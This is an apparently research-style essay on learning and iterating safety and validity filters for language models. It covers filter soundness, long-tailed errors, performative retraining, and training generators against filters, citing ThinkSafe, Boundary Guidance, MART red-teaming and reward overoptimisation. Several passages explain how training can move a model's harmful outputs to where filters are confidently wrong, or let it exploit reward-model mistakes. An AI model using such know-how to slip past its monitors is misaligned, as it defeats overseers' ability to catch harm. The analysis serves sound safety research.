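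Over several weeks, the company rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block and asked experts for comments. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results should now trigger the classifier much less often. Some false triggers remain, and the classifier still blocks, by design, professional work such as virology that could also help someone build a weapon.

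This update was mainly meant to reduce false triggers, which are easier to find than misses in a deployed system. Every switch to the weaker model leaves a record, and users complain about the unnecessary ones, whereas a miss looks like any other answer. The announcement gives a percentage for the fall in switches, but for misses it gives only the statement that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

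Loosening a filter also changes the error pattern. Before the update, Opus 5 answered many harmless biology questions, so users saw its mistakes. Fable 5 now answers most of these questions. Its mistakes on them would have been rare in earlier records of the deployed system because the old classifier kept it from answering.

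## Do more rounds remove the errors or scatter them?

Kim and colleagues leave this question open for cases like Llama-8B's TypeScript, where the errors changed between some rounds but the compile rate did not rise. For a fixed prompt, resampling can't spread errors out, because the ones that get through keep the same relative odds. But the early filters remove the common errors and leave the rare ones, so the remaining errors can look more scattered even as their total falls. The benefit of more rounds depends on whether each new filter lowers the error rate and how long the operator can keep finding errors to write filters for.

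### When a filter lowers the error rate

Suppose a share v of the outputs for some prompt is good, and a filter accepts a share τ of the good outputs and f of the bad ones. The odds of good to bad are

v : (1 − v) before filtering, and

τv : f(1 − v) after it.

The filter multiplies the odds that an output is valid by τ/f, so it raises validity exactly when τ is larger than f, which means it removes a larger fraction of the bad outputs than of the good ones.

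The condition compares fractions, so the number of bad outputs a filter must remove for each good one it rejects depends on how reliable the system already is. At 16% validity, where Qwen-1.5B started on TypeScript, the filter has to remove more than 5.25 bad outputs for each good one it rejects. At 95% validity, it has to remove more than one bad output for every 19 good ones it rejects.

PALLA's validation test, which limits false triggers to 1%, does not check this condition. Suppose 1,000 draws contain 160 good outputs and 840 bad ones, and a filter removes 8 good and 30 bad. The filter passes because its false triggers are 0.8% of draws, but the share of good outputs falls from 16% to 15.8%. The loss is tiny for one filter, but Qwen-1.5B has 132 filters, and Kim and colleagues test each one separately.

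The condition also has to hold for each prompt. For example, suppose a model answers two prompts 100 times each. The first prompt gives 5 good outputs and 95 bad ones, and the filter removes 45 of the bad. The second gives 60 good and 40 bad, and the filter removes 20 of the good. Overall, the filter removes a larger share of the bad outputs (33%) than of the good ones (31%). But if the system retries each prompt until an output passes, average validity falls from 32.5% to 29.5%, because validity rises from 5% to only 9% on the first prompt and falls from 60% to 50% on the second.

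### Errors too rare to learn

An operator can only write a filter for an error that appears often enough to recognise. If 500 outputs are labelled in each round and writing a filter takes about ten examples, an error that makes up less than 2% of outputs will usually appear too few times.

Ten examples is a guess, and may be too few. Kim and colleagues credit Qwen-1.5B's effective TS2304 filter to the 51 examples in the second batch, although the first batch already had 23.

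If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 modes, each mode makes up 0.4% of outputs and appears about twice per batch. The operator sees 200 bad outputs in every round but can't write a filter for any of them, so the error rate stays at 40%. One of the modes will appear ten times by chance less than once in 200 rounds.

Using larger batches or keeping old failures lowers the limit. PALLA learns each round's filters from that round's batch. If the operator instead saved the errors that no filter catches yet, each of the 100 modes would have ten examples after about five rounds.

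Resampling can also raise a rare error above the limit if the filters have removed enough other outputs. Suppose 10% of outputs are good, 85% share one common error, and ten rare errors make up 0.5% each. Once a filter catches the common error, 15% of outputs pass, and each rare error rises to 3.3% of those that pass, or about 17 examples per batch. The next round can then remove all ten rare errors.

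Rescaling works only for an unreliable model whose errors are concentrated. If a model is already 95% valid, rescaling can't raise an error that makes up 1.5% of outputs past 1.6%. Rescaling also fails when there are too many rare errors. If more than 50 error modes are equally common, none of them can reach 2% of outputs, even if the system produces nothing else.

### Long tails

Real errors probably fall between these extremes, with a few common modes and a long tail of rarer ones. A simple model makes the k-th most common mode proportional to k^(−1.5), so the fourth is one-eighth as common as the first. After K filters have removed the K most common modes, the remaining errors add up to roughly

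∫ x^(−1.5) dx from K to infinity = 2/√K,

in the same units. Halving the remaining errors therefore takes about four times as many filters. The rarest of those filters targets a mode that is only one-eighth as common, because 4^1.5 is 8, so finding it takes about eight times as many samples.

The table applies this to a model that starts with a 40% error rate and a single prompt. It assumes perfect filters and ten examples for each.

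| Filters | Original errors remaining | Error rate after resampling | Unfiltered outputs needed to learn the last filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 13.6% | 2,100 |
| 40 | 12% | 7.4% | 16,500 |
| 160 | 6% | 3.9% | 132,000 |
| 640 | 3% | 2.0% | 1,060,000 |

Sampling with the earlier filters running reduces the last column, but by no more than 40%, because the acceptance rate can't fall below 60%.

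With batches of 500, the error rate in this model would stop falling after two rounds. Three modes are above 2% in the first round, and removing them lowers the error rate to 21.4%. It also raises the fourth mode from 1.9% to 2.5%, so the second round can remove it. The fifth mode then rises to 1.84%, still below 2%, so further rounds of the same size leave the error rate at 19.4%, apart from lucky batches.

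The true tail of the error distribution may be longer. For MLIR, Kim and colleagues learned an average of 27 filters per model. The top three accounted for 48.6% of triggers and the top five for 64.2%. If triggers fell with a filter's rank k as k^(−1.5), those shares would be about 69% and 79%. A 1/k decline gives 47% and 59%, which is closer. The comparison is rough because it averages five models and includes only errors that some filter caught.

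Returns diminish even faster in fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed tests of almost 300 open-source programs and found that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. They estimated the results for larger numbers of machines by rescaling the timing of real runs, assuming that machines share their discoveries instantly, so the number of machines needed is probably higher. Doubling the samples in the k^(−1.5) model multiplies the number of learnable modes by about 1.6, whereas doubling the machines in their data adds only a fixed number of bugs.

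### Estimating the errors nobody has seen

An operator deciding whether to run another round wants to know how much error lies in modes that have never appeared. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred. Their *Good–Turing estimate* divides the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of samples.

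Suppose a batch of 500 outputs contains 100 bad ones. Three error modes appear 60, 20 and 8 times, two appear twice each, and eight appear once. The estimated share of future outputs with a kind of error not yet seen is 8/500, or about 1.6%. This works because each output can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 499, and exactly eight of the 500 have an error that doesn't appear among the others.

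The operator also can't fix some of the errors it has seen. In the earlier example with 100 modes of 0.4% each, a batch of 500 would contain about 27 modes seen once, which gives an estimate of 5.4% for the share of outputs with unseen errors. That estimate is accurate, but another 34.6% of outputs have errors that the operator has seen and still can't learn. The share of outputs whose error appeared fewer than ten times in the batch is more useful for planning, and here it is almost the full 40%. If that share stays high from round to round, the operator needs more samples rather than more rounds.

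The estimate also assumes independent draws, but draws in a batch built from a few prompts are not independent. Kim and colleagues drew five TypeScript programs for each of 100 problems. An error specific to one problem could appear five times and look common, even though it is little help in predicting errors on the next problem. A better estimate for new problems is the number of outputs whose error appeared on only one problem, divided by the total number of outputs.

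A batch with no errors gives an estimate of zero, which is dangerous if the errors are rare but catastrophic. Fuzzing researchers avoid this by counting something broader than errors, such as the parts of the program each input reaches. If every new bug requires reaching a new part of the program, the chance of reaching a new part is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. A safety team could do the same with types of output, but only if its categories were fine enough that any new kind of error would fall into a new one.

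### Why the estimates fail when sampling changes

The most effective fuzzers change what they sample during testing. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and produces later inputs by making small random changes to it. This makes a given bug more likely to turn up as testing continues. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the probabilities never change, so it mixes counts from when the bug was harder to reach with newer ones.

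Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially understate the remaining risk, so an engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the allowed level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, reports that one corrected estimator almost never understated the probability of discovering new behaviour. The bias also shrinks during a long run, as new discoveries become rarer and the sampling changes less.

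Later work found that the error can go in either direction. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) shuffle the inputs within short stretches of a run, during which the distribution changes little, and estimate the discovery rate as if each stretch came from a fixed distribution. Their forecasts had at most a tenth of the standard method's error on four of five programs.

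Filter learning has the same problem in a milder form. In the batch of 500 above, filters for the three common errors would reject 88 outputs, for an acceptance rate of 82.4%. If those filters caught none of the unseen errors, the estimated rate of unseen errors would rise from 1.6% to 1.9%. Pooling the old and new batches would make the estimate too low. But PALLA changes the distribution only between rounds, so the operator can avoid this bias by using only the latest batch. A system that updated its filters after every output would need corrections like those for fuzzers.

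### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Fuzzers and filters change their own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in general. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on data that the old model helped to create.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data after its deployment. Each round of retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data from the last one:

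θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) for data z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three assumptions:

- **Sensitivity.** A small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
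- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear minimum.
- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. At a factor of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value. The condition limits how far each update can shift the data, so the shift never undoes the progress from retraining.

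Retraining converges in a version of their coin-toss example. A forecaster gives probabilities for an event in two groups, whose natural rates are 30% and 70%. Each percentage point that a forecast moves away from 50% moves the true rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. Starting from 50%, the retrained forecasts for the second group are 70%, 74% and 74.8%, approaching 75%, where the forecast matches the true rate and retraining no longer changes it.

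But a more extreme forecast would be better than this stable one. A forecast of 83.3% would produce a true rate of 76.7%, so it would be deliberately too high, but it would make the event more predictable and lower the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss is strongly convex. Without such conditions, they can be far apart. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites cases where the stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

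Filter learning can settle on a bad result in a simpler way. With 100 modes of 0.4% each, every round returns an empty set of filters, so the procedure is at a fixed point with a 40% error rate. This fixed point is not stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because a better set of filters exists that the learner has too few examples to find.

### What a discrete filter breaks

The convergence theorem does not cover filters like PALLA's. Strong convexity and smoothness require the model to change gradually, but PALLA's filters are Python functions, which can't change gradually from one to another. Sensitivity is also a problem, because Qwen-1.5B's first filters almost eliminated an error that made up 52% of its outputs, a very large shift for one update. A classifier with an adjustable threshold has the same problem if many outputs share the same score, because moving the threshold slightly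 past that score accepts or rejects them all at once.

Perdomo and colleagues show what a sudden jump can do with an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. No prediction is stable, and a learner that retrains on the latest outcome predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 forever and is completely wrong every time.

A filter would alternate like this if the operator replaced it each round. Suppose error A is common, error B is less common, and each batch has enough examples to teach a filter only the more common error in that batch. The first filter catches A, so the next batch shows mostly B. A new filter trained only on that batch catches B and lets A back in. PALLA avoids this cycle by keeping every earlier filter, so for a fixed prompt its acceptance rate can only fall or stay the same, though progress can still stall.

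Farina and Perdomo show that learning from every round also helps when the data jump. In the 0-or-1 example, a learner that fits the average of all past outcomes approaches 1/2, the best prediction available. Their general theorem makes no assumption about how the model changes the data. The learning method must have no regret, which is the property behind DAgger's guarantee, and the system must pick at random among the models from all T rounds. On the data this mixture produces, its average loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most the total regret divided by T. For convex losses, this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

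The random choice is necessary because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one exists, finding it can be infeasible. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is computationally hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even when the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

The theorem removes the sensitivity condition, but it is less useful for running a safety filter. The learning methods that Farina and Perdomo analyse still need convex losses, and a simple count of misses and false triggers isn't convex. A random mixture would also handle some requests with the first round's weak filter, whereas PALLA applies all its filters to every output. And the guarantee is only relative to the other models the learner could have chosen. If every available filter misses the same rare errors, the mixture can be perfectly stable and still let all of them through.

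## What changes when the generator is trained against the filter?

Resampling only selects among the model's outputs, so it can make an accepted output at most 1/α times as common, where α is the fraction of outputs the filter accepts. Training against the filter changes the model, and can turn an output that it almost never produced into its usual answer.

Developers often train against a filter with reinforcement learning. The software samples an output y, gives it a reward r(y), and adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Most systems also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β. The best possible model for this combined goal gives each output a probability proportional to

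P(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

If the reward is 1 for passing the filter and 0 for failing, the probability of every passing output grows by the same factor, which never exceeds 1/α. Graded rewards remove this cap. For example, a filter might accept everything a model writes but score every output 0.5, except for one error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs and scores 1. Resampling would change nothing. With the score as the reward and β at 0.05, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of the error by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the error makes up 69% of its outputs. Without the penalty, even a pass-or-fail reward doesn't cap the growth, because a model that always repeats one bad output earns the full reward if the filter misses it.

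Training can move probability to good outputs in the same way. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with a token mask in place, to make good outputs more likely among the valid ones. The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained ones under the same mask. The reward combined two measures: how likely the original model was to write the output, and how well it could reconstruct the input from that output. When the reward used only one measure, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. The likelihood measure, for instance, tends to favour generic outputs that ignore the input.

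### Training on accepted outputs

The mildest method collects outputs that the filter accepts and trains the model to imitate them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove that these outputs are the smallest change that satisfies the filter. They measure change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖P), which is the average of log(D(y)/P(y)) over outputs drawn from D. For any distribution D that contains only accepted outputs,

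KL(D‖P) = −log α + KL(D‖Q).

Suppose P is the original model's output distribution, Q is the distribution after filtering, and α is the probability that the filter accepts an output from P. Every accepted output y has P(y) = αQ(y), so any distribution D over accepted outputs satisfies KL(D‖P) = KL(D‖Q) − log α. Since α is fixed and KL(D‖Q) is zero only when D equals Q, Q is the closest accepted distribution to the original model in KL divergence. Training on accepted outputs therefore targets the distribution that resampling produces.

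Fine-tuning never hits this target exactly. Let δ be the divergence from the target to the trained model. Without a filter, the trained model produces outputs that the filter would reject with probability at most 1 − e^(−δ). The same limit applies to any kind of output that the target lacks. At δ = 0.1, an error that never appears in the target could still make up 9.5% of the trained model's outputs, however rare it was originally. If every output has a score between 0 and 1, such as whether it is correct, the trained model's average differs from the original's by at most

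1 − α + √(δ/2).

These limits are weak for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.001 per token gives δ = 1 over 1,000 tokens. The trained model could then produce rejected outputs up to 63% of the time, and its accuracy could change by more than 70 points. Lee and colleagues note that their proof does not show that δ is small in practice.

The ThinkSafe method also departs from the ideal target by design. A model that tends to comply with harmful requests produces few refusals to learn from, so when ThinkSafe samples answers to harmful prompts, it adds an instruction to refuse. This raises the acceptance rate but can change the relative probabilities of the accepted answers. The target stays the same only if the instruction multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor.

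Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. But the filter seems to have contributed little, since it rejected only 0.35% of the model's answers to harmful prompts once the instruction was in place.

A comparison without the instruction did much worse than ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, it slightly raised the average of three harmful-response rates and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%. But the comparison kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers passed, so it isn't a fair test of training on accepted outputs. Under that rule, a prompt with a 95% acceptance rate would be kept 77% of the time, and one with a 50% rate only 3%. The training data therefore contained very few of the prompts the model most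 needed to improve on.

Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and measured most of the harm, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from harmful outputs that it failed to detect. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with WildGuard as the filter and still measured harm with Llama Guard 3. Qwen3-4B's harm rate on HarmBench was almost the same, at 9.5%. This makes it less likely that the model had learned to exploit Llama Guard 3's mistakes, unless WildGuard makes the same ones.

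### Steering away from the threshold

Developers also train models on a filter's verdicts so that the filter rejects fewer outputs. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that this training pushes outputs to just inside the limit of what the filter accepts, where the filter is least reliable.

Suppose a filter gives each output a score t, an accurate probability that the output is harmful, and rejects the output if t is at least 0.5. The filter is wrong with probability t when it accepts an output and 1 − t when it rejects one, so its chance of a mistake is 50% at the threshold but only 5% at scores of 0.05 or 0.95. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that the system does worst at the threshold if, as the score rises, the value of accepting an output never rises and the value of rejecting it never falls, and the two values are equal at the threshold.

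Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses the reward

u(y) + |t(y) − 0.5|,

where u is a separate reward model's rating of usefulness. The second term gives a clearly harmful output as much reward as a clearly harmless one, because the filter can easily reject it. In their system, a refusal replaces every rejected output.

Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. GPT-4.1 rated what the filtered system released for harm from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table also shows models trained on the usefulness rating u alone.

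| Model | Harm: untrained | Harm: u only | Harm: full reward | Helpfulness: untrained | Helpfulness: u only | Helpfulness: full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.71 |

Training moved scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%. But for the three Qwen models, training on the usefulness rating alone reduced harm about as much as training on the full reward. The threshold term clearly reduced harm further only for Gemma.

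Even without the usefulness rating, the threshold term reduced harm in all four models, although the smallest became much less helpful because it refused almost everything. The size of the reduction also depends on the training algorithm. The threshold term alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 0.19 to 0.03 with one algorithm, but only to 0.16 with another. Ball and Haupt did not test the usual approach of rewarding low filter scores, so their results can't show that avoiding the threshold works better.

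Boundary Guidance could also move errors toward outputs that the filter misclassifies with high confidence, as Ball and Haupt acknowledge. The threshold term gives a harmful output with a score of 0.01 the same reward as a harmless output with that score. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are borderline and 2% are harmful outputs that the filter scores at 0.01. If training spreads the borderline share evenly over the other outputs, the share of these harmful outputs rises only to 2.5%. If producing them is the easiest way to avoid the threshold, their share could rise to 22%.

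The ratings suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. GPT-4.1, which was not part of the training, gave lower harm ratings to every model trained with the full reward. For models trained on the threshold term alone, both GPT-4.1 and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave lower harm ratings. Harm also fell when Ball and Haupt used weaker filters, which should be confidently wrong more often. With ShieldGemma-2B, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10, so the model may simply have avoided answering. Average ratings could also hide a rare but severe kind of harm.

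One variant did make the system more harmful. It rewarded higher harm scores on prompts that a classifier judged unsafe, which was meant to make harmful answers more blatant and so easier to catch. For Qwen2.5-14B, rejected answers rose from 33 to 305, but the average harm of the answers the system released also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27. The model had learned to comply more openly, and the filter missed some of its answers, including one that gave tips for cheating in a mathematics exam.

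### When people and the filter disagree

Comparing a filter's verdicts with people's before and after training can show whether the generator's errors have shifted toward ones the filter misses. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for an early scheme that trained two models in turn. One wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and the other, the target, answered them. Reward models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. In each round, the successful attacks became training data for the attacker, and the safe and helpful answers became training data for the target. Redwood also used attacks as training data, but to train its injury filter rather than the generator.

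| Answers that the reward model rated unsafe | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| New attack prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the second round, the target improved on the fixed test but the attacker succeeded slightly more often, so the fixed test alone would have missed the new weaknesses. After four rounds, attacks succeeded so rarely that Ge and colleagues expected to have too little training data for another round. They suggested adding human attackers or other attack methods.

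People also rated the answers to the fixed test prompts. Before training, they flagged 17.2% as unsafe, far fewer than the reward model did. After training, they flagged 8.0%, more than the reward model's 4.8%, so at least 40% of the answers that people flagged must have passed the reward model. The target had become safer by both measures, but the share of answers flagged fell by 54% for people and by 85% for the reward model, which had selected the target's training data. The reversal did not occur on a separate set of test prompts, where the reward model still flagged more answers than people did after training.

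### Retraining the reward model as well

If training moves errors to outputs that a reward model scores wrongly, an operator can label the new outputs and retrain the reward model. *Iterated RLHF* repeats this cycle. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the generator trains on the reward model's scores. *Overoptimisation* occurs when those scores keep rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse.

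In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four iterations of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing such methods. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the oracle, replaced the people. The learned reward models had only 70 million parameters, so they made plenty of mistakes for the generator to exploit. In each iteration, the current generator answered 1,000 instructions, the oracle compared the answers, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons.

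After the first iteration, the oracle's scores collapsed once the generator's divergence from its starting point reached about 200. Resampling could not move it that far in practice. The divergence from P to Q is −log α, so a filter would have to accept only about one draw in 10⁸⁷. By the fourth iteration, generators that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at such divergences. The gap between the learned reward and the oracle's had narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third iteration, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

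Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one iteration to the next:

- **Training data.** Reward models did best when they learned from all the comparisons so far, as in DAgger. Using only the latest comparisons was worse, and so was a mixed sample of the same size from every iteration. The benefit may therefore come mostly from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the end.
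- **Reward function.** Averaging the reward models from all iterations, or taking the lowest of their scores, worked no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both methods nearly matched pooling the data.
- **Starting model.** Restarting each iteration from the original model was the most reliable choice. Generators that continued from the previous iteration often could not recover from early overoptimisation. Their outputs had become less varied, and the oracle's average score for them never rose above zero in the last two iterations. Starting from a blend of earlier generators gave steady progress but did not catch up with restarting, and could not rescue the worst runs.

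PALLA avoids the problem of a bad starting point because it changes only the filters. If a filter is harmful, the operator can delete it and still have the original model.

### Reweighting old labels

Labelling new outputs in every iteration takes time and money. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels instead. As when a filter changes, these labels stay correct, but the new generator may produce the labelled answers more or less often. The method weights each labelled pair by

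[P_new(a) × P_new(b)] / [P_old(a) × P_old(b)],

where a and b are the two answers. If the current generator is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. The reward model then learns as if its examples came from the current generator.

The correction gives the best available reward model for the current generator if labels are unlimited. When they are limited, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, W, so if W doubles, the same guarantee requires roughly four times as many labels. The weights become unreliable when the generator has changed so much that a few pairs account for most of the total weight.

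That happens quickly with text because the ratios multiply over tokens. If each token in two 106-token answers is 10% more likely than before, the pair's weight is about 600 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into 1.02. This keeps training stable but removes almost all the correction.

Even so, the method did well at summarising Reddit posts. The reward model was retrained after each stage of generator training, and a larger reward model compared the summaries with reference ones. Over three runs with Pythia-1B, the generator's summaries won 73.6% of the comparisons after three stages, against 62.9% with standard training. In a single run of up to five stages, the win rate levelled off at about 75%.

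Much of this gain may not come from the reweighting. At each stage, the method also penalizes distance from the latest generator instead of the original one, which lets the generator move further overall. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The penalty change accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points are only modest evidence for reweighting, since results varied by two or three points between runs.

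Reweighting also can't supply labels for outputs that the old generator never produced. The summarisation experiments used about 278,000 labelled pairs, which would almost certainly not include an error that originally appeared once in a billion outputs. If training then made that error common, the operator would need to sample the new generator and label its outputs.

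## What does a check made before filtering say about the filtered system?

A test result can go out of date when the filters change, even if nobody retrains the model. PALLA tests its first filters on unfiltered outputs, and the system then uses them alongside other filters, in some cases more than a hundred. How much of the test result still applies depends on what the test counted and how much the other filters reject.

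### What distributional soundness promises

Kim and colleagues define distributional soundness over a whole domain, such as TypeScript problems. They first average the model's output probabilities over the prompts p in that domain:

P_D(y) = Σ Pr(p) × P(y | p), summed over all prompts p.

A filter is distributionally sound within ε if the good outputs it rejects have a total probability below ε under P_D.

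This total is a share of all outputs, so the same ε is stricter for some models than others. On TypeScript, 16% of Qwen-1.5B's outputs are valid, so a filter just inside the 1% limit could reject one valid program in 16. If fewer than 1% of a model's outputs are valid, a filter that rejects everything stays within the limit.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, describe the same problem for programs that learn to generate valid strings from examples. When valid strings are very rare, the rule "nothing is valid" is almost never wrong across all strings but is useless for generating valid ones. Their method therefore sets the permitted error in proportion to the share of strings that are valid.

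Exact soundness would not depend on probabilities, but it is often undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine it in every case. Suppose an oracle treats the first part of a text as a computer program, and accepts the text if that program stops within as many steps as there are characters in the rest. The oracle always gives an answer, because it runs the program for only a limited number of steps. But a filter that rejects the first part is sound only if the program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Ordinary code is less extreme, but Melcer and colleagues point out that adding text can make unparseable code valid.

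Distributional soundness replaces this question with one that can be answered by sampling, but the answer holds only for the distribution the samples came from. For example, the filter against blank space is harmless on Qwen-1.5B but triggers on most of Gemma's outputs.

The catch rate, the usual measure of success, hid this problem. It counts only bad outputs, so a filter that rejects nearly everything scores very well. Qwen-1.5B's filters caught 100% of Gemma's invalid programs, the highest figure for any pair of models on the task, but this one filter caught all of them. Without it, the figure was 56%.

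### How 1% can become 10%

A filter's false triggers can also become more common when the model stays the same. For a given prompt, let R be the set of good outputs that a filter rejects, with total probability ε before any filtering. Now add other filters that accept a share α of draws. Each output they accept becomes 1/α times as common, and each output they reject disappears. The share of the remaining outputs that belongs to R is therefore

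Q(R) = Σ P(y)/α ≤ ε/α,

where the sum covers the outputs in R that the other filters accept. If ε is 1% and α is 0.1, false triggers can reach 10%.

Q(R) reaches its worst case, ε/α, whenever the other filters have no false triggers, because they then accept everything in R. Suppose 1,000 draws contain 60 good outputs, 10 of which begin with blank space. A filter that rejects outputs beginning with blank space has a false-trigger rate of 1% on these draws. If the other filters remove 900 bad outputs and no good ones, those 10 are among the 100 that remain, and the rate rises to 10%.

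As a share of good outputs, though, false triggers are 10 out of 60 both before and after the other filters. For a fixed prompt, a limit on this share therefore still holds after the other filters, as long as they reject nothing good. If they accept only a share τ of good outputs, the false-trigger share can grow by a factor of at most 1/τ.

Statisticians have measured a similar jump in *conformal prediction*, which gives each case a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, averaged over all cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset where the sets should have missed the right answer at most 1% of the time. Among the compounds a chemist would pursue, those whose sets contained only the answer "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. If the overall miss rate was 1%, the bound implies that these compounds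 made up no more than about 3% of the total.

The bound ε/α applies to each prompt separately, and it can be far too low if ε and α are averaged over prompts. Suppose a model receives two prompts equally often. On the easy one, no filter ever triggers. On the hard one, 1.5% of outputs are good, the other filters accept 3% of outputs, including all the good ones, and a new filter rejects every good output. The new filter's average false-trigger rate is 0.75%, so it passes the 1% test. Dividing this by the average acceptance rate, 51.5%, gives an estimate of about 1.5% after filtering. The actual rate is 0% on the easy prompt and 50% on the hard one, an average of 25%, and every output released for the hard prompt is now bad.

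### What the 1% test could detect

Kim and colleagues estimated false triggers from small samples. Qwen-14B's MLIR programs compiled 27.5% of the time, so a learning batch of 50 would contain about 14 valid ones. A filter that rejects a share r of valid programs would accept all 14 with probability (1 − r)¹⁴, which is 5% when r is about 19%. If a filter accepts all 14, that therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that it rejects fewer than about 19% of valid programs.

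The table gives the same calculation for other batches from the unfiltered models, assuming no false triggers. The numbers of valid outputs are estimates based on the study's validity rates.

| Model and task | Outputs in batch | Valid outputs | Upper limit, share of all outputs | Upper limit, share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, MLIR | 50 | 14 | 5.8% | 19% |
| Qwen-1.5B, SQL | 130 | 33 | 2.3% | 8.7% |
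| Qwen-1.5B, TypeScript | 500 | 80 | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-12B, TypeScript | 500 | 475 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The TypeScript and SQL limits are too optimistic because each batch contains five outputs per problem, and outputs for the same problem are likely to resemble each other. Showing that a filter rejects fewer than 1% of valid outputs takes about 300 independent valid outputs without a false trigger.

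Adding filters makes the guarantee weaker still. The probability that at least one filter makes a mistake is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. For Qwen-1.5B's 132 TypeScript filters, that sum could be as high as 132%, and the limit becomes useless after just 16 filters because only 16% of the model's outputs are valid. The true probability may be far lower, because most filters may have almost no false triggers and several may reject the same programs.

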